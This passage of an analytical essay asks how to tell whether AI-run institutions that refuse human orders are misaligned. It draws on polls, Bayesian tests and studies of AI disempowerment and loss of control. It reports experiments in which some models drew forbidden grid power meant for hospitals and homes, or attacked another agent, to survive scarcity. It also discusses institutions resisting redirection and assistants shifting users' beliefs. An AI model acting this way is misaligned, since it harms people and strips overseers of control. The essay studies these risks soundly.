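Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential was concentrated in personal matters, appearing in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Users mostly asked for this treatment. They asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and seldom argued with the answer.

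The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, users who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave below-average ratings. So did users whose value judgments had apparently shifted away from their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

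People therefore seem to revise their approval when they can see what has gone wrong, but not when the AI has changed what they believe about the world. So high ratings for the fictional country's health service would be weak evidence of good care if the service also shaped what patients believed about it.

The data are limited because people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The researchers also detected some of the harm partly through regret, so low ratings in those cases are not very surprising. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, a desire theorist should count handing over some decisions as a benefit.

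Training an AI on people's ratings could in principle reward it for taking decisions away from them. To check, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and is used to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged dependence nor discouraged it.

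### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they reject AI rule. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. In her summary of the questions, 68% want "humans making all major decisions", 67% view an AI-run future negatively, and 59% reject "living in a world run by superintelligent AI". She also reports that 65% oppose a world without work and only 20% would welcome one.

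Teslo calls the results "a rejection of AI gone right", since the questions concerned futures that AI companies describe as success. But respondents may not have believed that these futures would go right. Someone who expects a superintelligent ruler to turn on them has a good reason to reject it, even if they care only about results. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, also complained in *Polling as Propaganda* (March 2026) that an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI was really a messaging document for the Democratic Party.

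Other pollsters have found similar attitudes, at least on the general question. In an AP-NORC poll in October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This too could reflect a wish for safety, because by then people had heard a good deal about AI systems escaping control and causing harm.

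Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to holding results fixed when it asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Just 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% were apparently willing to accept less accurate readings to avoid relying on AI. The 81% are harder to interpret, since a doctor and an AI together might catch more than the AI would alone, and these respondents may have wanted both for the sake of better results.

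People seem much more favorable to AI when the alternative is their own politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries said they would rather have AI make policy decisions than politicians. This was more than three years before ChatGPT, so they can hardly have been judging AI by its performance.

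The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has asked related questions in its Global Dialogues, a series of surveys across dozens of countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of the 1,052 participants in the fourth round thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project found almost the same share, 36.6%, among the 1,103 participants in the ninth round.

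Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and, in a separate answer, 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes this finding as 58% of people trusting AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but some people may have trusted both. From those two numbers alone, the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%. People can also trust a chatbot that answers their own questions without wanting it to govern.

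The 37% measures belief that AI could make better decisions, not support for a handover. Someone can believe this and still refuse to be ruled by AI. Participants in the ninth round also strongly preferred AI help in working through political issues and making their own informed choices. So the American and global results may conflict less than they seem to. Many people think poorly of their politicians, would gladly take an AI's advice, and want humans to keep the decision.

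### After decades of good rule

None of this evidence comes from people who have lived under successful AI institutions. Participants in the experiments gave up small sums for control that lasted minutes. Poll respondents gave up nothing, so their answers probably overstate how much they would sacrifice to keep humans in control. Those answers may also reflect a dislike of the unfamiliar that would fade after twenty years of good results.

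Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that Americans still prefer humans to make consequential decisions, even though 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But using a chatbot for two years does little to prepare people to judge an AI-run health service. If citizens did come to accept such a service, critics could still ask whether they had changed their minds on reflection or developed adaptive preferences.

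There are a few closer parallels in human government. Hong Kong's people have been among the richest and longest-lived in the world, but they have never chosen their chief executive by popular vote. In 2019, huge crowds demanded universal suffrage, and in that November's district elections, with turnout at 71%, pro-democracy candidates won more than four-fifths of the seats. Decades of prosperity had not stopped people from wanting control they had never had. But fear of what the government would do also played a large part, since the protests began over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China.

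A vote in Liechtenstein is evidence for the opposite view. The country's prince can veto laws that voters have approved in a referendum, and in 2012 the country voted on whether to take that power away. About 76% chose to let him keep it. Prosperous, well-governed people turned down a real chance to increase their control, roughly as a defender of AI rule would predict. But they kept their constitutional power to abolish the monarchy by a referendum that the prince can't veto. Citizens of the fictional country have no such power over their institutions.

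## Which observations would settle the disagreement

The worked case stipulates that control fell to 0.05. People in a real country would not have that figure. They would see health and incomes improving, which could happen in at least three different situations.

Institutions in the responsive world change course when people redirect them, even if the change upsets their plans or cuts their budgets. Institutions in the guardian and indifferent worlds refuse. In the guardian world they protect people even when they must sacrifice a lot to do so, while in the indifferent world they serve people only as long as this takes few resources. A health service in the indifferent world might run excellent wards for twenty years because electricity and land cost it little, then close them when a shortage made both valuable for something else.

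Supporters of either definition would approve of the responsive world and could condemn the indifferent one. A supporter of the welfare-based definition might have to wait for the shortage before condemning it, unless she also counts how people would fare if conditions changed. The two sides would disagree permanently only about the guardian world, so much of the practical dispute depends on finding out which world people live in.

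### Why rising welfare settles so little

Suppose an observer thinks the responsive and indifferent worlds equally likely, and expects welfare to rise with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Once she sees it rise, her probability for the responsive world should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

She has learned almost nothing, because she expected good news either way. Now suppose people order an institution to do something costly to it, and that such orders take effect with probability 0.8 in the responsive world and 0.1 in the indifferent one. A single success moves even odds to

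0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

With these invented numbers, it would take about eighteen years of rising welfare to provide as much evidence as one successful order, even if each year were independent evidence. The years aren't independent, because cheap electricity this year usually means cheap electricity next year, and an indifferent health service would do well in both.

Adding the guardian world requires another kind of observation:

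| Probability of the observation | Responsive | Guardian | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare rises | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A costly redirection succeeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Institutions protect people when that is costly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the observer initially considers the three worlds equally likely and a costly redirection fails, the probability of the responsive world drops to 10% and the other two rise to 45% each, so she still can't tell which of those two she is in. If a drought then makes hospitals expensive to run and the institutions keep them open anyway, the guardian world rises to 74% and the indifferent one falls to 9%. If they close the hospitals, the indifferent world rises to 79%.

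She needs both tests because institutions in the responsive world would also keep the hospitals open, on people's orders. In the fictional country, 95 of every 100 attempts fail, which nearly rules out the responsive world, provided the attempts were fair tests. It is still unclear whether the country's institutions are guardians or merely indifferent.

### Orders against an institution's interest

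An institution's interest here means whatever it works to keep or increase, such as its budget, computing power or authority. The home-care referendum is a weak test unless home care would take some of these away from the health service. Voters would learn more by ordering the service to hand its drug purchasing to a rival agency, or to let a human planning office overrule it.

A success is weaker evidence if the institution can recognise a test. An indifferent institution trying to look responsive might comply in 60% of such cases, so one success would raise the probability that the institution is truly responsive only from 50% to 57%. Unannounced orders with stakes that rise over time would be harder to game.

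People may also never think of the order that the institution would refuse. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call one version of this problem agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as practically invisible, because people don't know about the options they never see. If the health service drafted all six plans on a ballot, it could carry out the winning plan every time and score perfectly, so some of the plans would have to come from outside the service. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a blunter method, in which those in power produce agreement by restricting what people can do or say. That could also raise the success rate, since only acceptable requests would remain.

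Failed orders can mislead too. Even in a healthy democracy, property law and the courts limit a majority's power to have a particular company's data centre switched off. A low success rate is therefore evidence of lost control only if similar orders used to succeed, or still succeed in comparable countries.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for this kind of loss. They propose three, drawn from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

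A hypothetical health board has five human members and four AI members, and decides by majority vote. The humans can pass any motion on their own, but the AI members need at least one human vote. If the board adds four more AI members, a motion needs seven of thirteen votes. The humans then need at least two AI votes, while any seven of the eight AI members can pass a motion without a human vote. All five humans are still on the board, so a report on its human membership would show no change.

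These metrics work best where formal votes determine what happens. Humans could hold every seat in the fictional country's parliament, and so form every decisive coalition on paper, while ministries ignored what parliament passed. To know which coalitions were decisive in practice, someone would still have to test whether decisions took effect.

Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs too, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. But if a board approves 99% of an AI's recommendations, the board may be careless, or the recommendations may be good. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, raises a similar problem with statistics on AI use, because people who have AI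 write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered.

The post suggests testing overseers with cases they ought to flag. If the health board received 50 plans with serious planted faults and caught 45, its high approval rate would be reassuring. If it caught only two, its members would be rubber-stamping. One reply points out that overseers can also spot a fault but do nothing, for fear of liability, or respond too slowly. Auditors should therefore follow each planted fault through to the final decision to see whether the decision changes.

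Combining such measures into one number would hide similarities and differences among the three worlds. An average of welfare and costly protection, for instance, would give the responsive and guardian worlds about the same score. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite indicator of how power is shifting among the groups that build, use and live with AI, which might help show a broad trend. Sienicki and Sienicki's suggestion is more useful here. They would keep economic benefit, oversight, contestable authority and the capacity to recover as separate measures, because these can move in different directions.

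### Trial periods of human operation

Officials in a randomly chosen district could run the health service without its AI systems for one month a year. This would test whether the institution gives up the work and whether people can do it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise, institutional knowledge and deliberative bodies they would need.

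Suppose the service hands over the district and waiting times double. The handover is evidence that the institution responds to human control, but people have also learned that using their control can mean longer waits. That might discourage them from using it, and after enough years they might no longer be able to. Long waits in the first month are also weak evidence about the twelfth, since officials would still be learning.

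Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, and counts her as no less empowered. Similarly, officials who can't write a hospital plan by hand may still be able to judge one. They would fail a trial that banned all AI because they lacked a skill they might not need. A fairer trial would let them use any system except the one in charge, but it would prove little if every available system came from the same developer or shared the same faults.

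A successful month in one district doesn't show that the whole country could manage. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that results from recovery exercises apply to a large disruption only under assumptions about which resources survive and which dependencies the parts share. The district's officials could borrow staff and medicines from neighbouring districts, which wouldn't be possible if the whole country took back all its institutions at once.

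An indifferent institution, or a guardian, could safely lend people control for a month if it was sure of getting it back. The officials may therefore learn more by announcing on the last day that they mean to continue than they would from the trial itself.

### Shocks that make people expensive

Distinguishing guardians from indifferent institutions requires a situation in which an institution must give up something to look after people. In a power shortage, for example, a health service might have to choose between running its wards and running its own data centres. A guardian would cut power to the data centres first.

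Researchers have tried small versions of this on AI models. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of the same model into a simulation in which each used one unit of power a turn and had to last 13 turns. The copies could draw power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that, according to their instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. They needed neither source when power was plentiful, and equal shares of the battery would have kept all four running when it was scarce.

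Across 570 runs with 11 models, five models changed their conduct significantly as power became scarcer. Copies of Qwen-2.5-72B tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never did so in either condition. Scarcity therefore revealed a tendency that was partly hidden when power was plentiful. But Qwen's use of the grid when power was plentiful is arguably more worrying than the increase, because its copies were harming people even when doing so didn't help them survive, which is worse than indifference as defined here.

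These models are several generations old, and their instructions explicitly labeled using the grid a major ethical violation. A real health service would involve thousands of small budget decisions without such labels, some of which would happen to shorten lives.

Models may also behave differently when they interpret a situation as a game. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another AI agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials under extreme scarcity, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The reported averages are consistent with only six trials per condition, so the rates are rough. Still, a drop from five attacks to one suggests that a model's behavior in a simulated famine might be a poor guide to its behavior in a real one.

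In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some models gave up their places in a computing queue to other models, even though this set back their own jobs. But the beneficiaries were AI systems, not people, and Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own families than for others. The test has to record who benefits, because an institution could be generous in a shortage and still leave people without power if it was generous to other machines.

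The paper also found that Claude's willingness to help depended on how large a sacrifice helping required. This suggests that guardians and indifferent institutions differ by degree. If a drought raises the cost of hospital care by 10% and the institution keeps providing it, that shows only that the institution will pay 10% more. It might stop at 50%, and people would need to observe shocks of different sizes to find its limit.

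Nobody should cause a famine to run this test, so people would mostly have to wait for natural shocks and say in advance what they would count as protection. Großmann (2026) explains in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any bad outcome as misalignment, and the charge becomes impossible to test. Without a standard set in advance, an institution's admirers could also excuse any number of closed wards as unavoidable.

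Even an institution that clearly passes this test may be protecting people through a shortage because it still needs their work or taxes. The protection is evidence for the guardian world only if the institution expects nothing in return.

### Welfare figures from outside

The first three tests assume that welfare really is rising. Outside statisticians could check this, and their findings would also help distinguish the two worlds in which institutions refuse orders. Suppose they would find inflated official figures with probability 0.1 in the guardian world and 0.5 in the indifferent one. Starting from even odds, finding inflated figures would raise the probability of the indifferent world to 83%. If the figures proved accurate, the probability of the guardian world would rise to only 64%, because an indifferent institution has little reason to lie while caring for people takes few resources.

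A guardian might also exaggerate, perhaps to spare people worry. This would be ordinary paternalism, but it would make the guardian look worse than it was. Statisticians could partly distinguish kindness from a worse motive by checking which figures were wrong. An overly optimistic prognosis is easier to explain as kindness than a hidden rise in deaths on low-cost wards.

Collecting independent data on this scale is feasible. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to help measure over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, going back to 1789. A similar network could record both welfare and what happens to attempts at redirection. Its weakness would be that the experts' judgments depend on their sources. If they all learned about the health service through AI systems that the service supplied, thousands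 of them could agree because they were repeating the same source.

### Asking people who have lived under both

John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. The same method could compare two kinds of government. A thousand volunteers could spend five years in a district with AI-run institutions and five in one with human-run institutions, with half starting in each. Afterwards, fully informed about the other tests, they would say which kind of government they preferred.

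The order matters because people get used to the arrangement they live under. If each group mostly chose the district it had just left, habit could probably explain the choice. But if 70% of both groups chose the AI-run district, a simple preference for the latest arrangement couldn't explain the result. The experiment also has to be run while people still remember the earlier institutions. In year twenty of the worked case, most adults do, but by year eighty almost nobody would.

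This evidence can't identify which world people live in, because they might be equally happy under a guardian and under an indifferent institution that had never faced a shortage. It is relevant to how much they value the guardian world, but the institutions can influence that judgment. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it, and suggests that long contact with AI might make people more willing to let it act on its own. Boudreaux says losing agency could feel like relief. Users of AI assistants already tend to approve of conversations that could disempower them.

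Trust may even grow because people can't check AI decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that these decisions look most legitimate in fields too complex for people to evaluate, since they appear objective and nobody can show otherwise. If so, the volunteers' approval would be least informative about the institutions that mattered most. The paper's argument is conceptual and untested.

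One safeguard would be to record people's goals before they moved and judge the results by those. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) builds an index along these lines for a person who takes advice from an AI:

Loss = value she could have attained alone − value she can expect with the advice

The index uses the volunteer's original goals to value both what she could have achieved alone and what she achieves with the advice. If she could have reached 0.50 alone and reaches 0.70 with the advice, she has gained 0.20. If she reaches 0.40, she has lost 0.10, however pleased she is. The paper leaves changes in people's goals to later work, and they are the hard part here. Keeping her goals fixed protects her from manipulation, but it also counts some learning as a loss. For example, the index would record a loss if she came to care less about politics because she had discovered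 music.

### When every fact is known

No test can settle the disagreement once both sides agree on how the health service behaves and will behave. Suppose the results point clearly to the guardian world. The service refuses orders, but it halved its own computing in a drought to keep the wards open, outside statisticians confirm its figures, and most people who have lived under both arrangements prefer this one. Suppose also that everyone is certain this will continue. Supporters of the welfare-based definition would still call the service aligned and supporters of the control-based definition would still call it misaligned, even though they would predict the same result for every future test.

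The two sides may disagree only about what the word "misalignment" means. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed checking for this by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Each side could say how far it would let the outcome index fall from 0.80 to restore the control index to 0.60. If both would accept 0.78 and refuse 0.65, they want the same things from government but label them differently. If one would accept 0.70 and the other would refuse even 0.79, they disagree about how much control is worth apart from its results.

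In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three ideals behind the word "alignment" in AI research. The first is that a system reliably does the task people give it. The second is that it doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society, and the third is that it doesn't optimise for undesirable effects in the world. They argue that using one word for all three hides disagreements about values behind definitions that look technical.

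The guardian health service may pass the first test if its developers asked only for healthy patients. Under the second and third, the verdict depends on whether a public's loss of control is "undesirable" when everyone is well, which is the question the definition was supposed to settle. Jha and colleagues advise researchers to keep an ideal separate from the proxies they use to measure it. Redirection rates and survival rates are proxies, and even if researchers measured both perfectly, people would still have to decide which ideal they held.

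Although observations can't settle a dispute about value, one answer may still be better than the other. People can test their views for consistency, and arguments of this kind do change minds. Someone who accepts the guardian but condemns a kind slave owner has to name a difference other than the guardian's reliability, since the slave owner could be reliable too. Someone who condemns the guardian but is glad when judges strike down a popular law must also explain the difference, perhaps by pointing out that people can amend a constitution.

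### A definition for warning and a definition for judging

Asking what people need the word "misaligned" to do could also help settle the disagreement. Researchers already choose definitions partly for this reason. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. This helps developers separate misalignment from honest mistakes, such as when a system tells someone a joke about death without knowing they are at a funeral. But unless losing control is itself a harm, an indifferent health service would not count as misaligned until the shortage, because it harms nobody before then.

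*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the word "misalignment" for a different purpose. It examines the argument that misaligned AI will disempower humanity, and observes that ordinary misalignment, meaning somewhat undesirable goals, is too weak to support that conclusion. The argument requires that systems give human disempowerment much less negative weight than they should. A guardian might well be misaligned in this sense, depending on how much weight it should give to human disempowerment.

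For an early warning, the control-based definition has clear advantages. People can test redirection while welfare is still rising and they may still have time to act. The warning will sometimes go off in a guardian world, as a smoke alarm sometimes goes off over burnt toast. Suppose an unnecessary alarm costs 1, in reviews and delayed improvements, and a missed indifferent institution costs 20. If p is the probability of the indifferent world, raising the alarm is worthwhile when

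20p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above about 5%. In the earlier example, the indifferent world still had a probability of 9% after the institutions had protected people through one shock, so the alarm should stay on. A second, independent shock with the same result would bring it down to about 1%, and the alarm could stop.

Unlike a warning, a final verdict might be used to decide whether to dismantle an institution, blame its developers or copy it in another country. A warning that treats every refusal as misalignment would be a poor basis for closing hospitals that a guardian was running well. But people can't rely on a verdict that waits for harm to warn them, because in the indifferent world the harm arrives after they have lost the means to respond. The welfare-based definition also needs a time limit to serve as a verdict. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer,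 the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers did great harm decades later, that system would count as misaligned under a definition based on eventual results, although nobody could have known it at the time.

Choosing a definition by its use would end many arguments in which one person is giving a warning and another is making a judgment. It can't end all of them, because how bad a false alarm is also depends on values. The calculation above counts an alarm in the guardian world as a mistake with a loss of 1, but supporters of the control-based definition who value control for its own sake would say that the alarm was correct.
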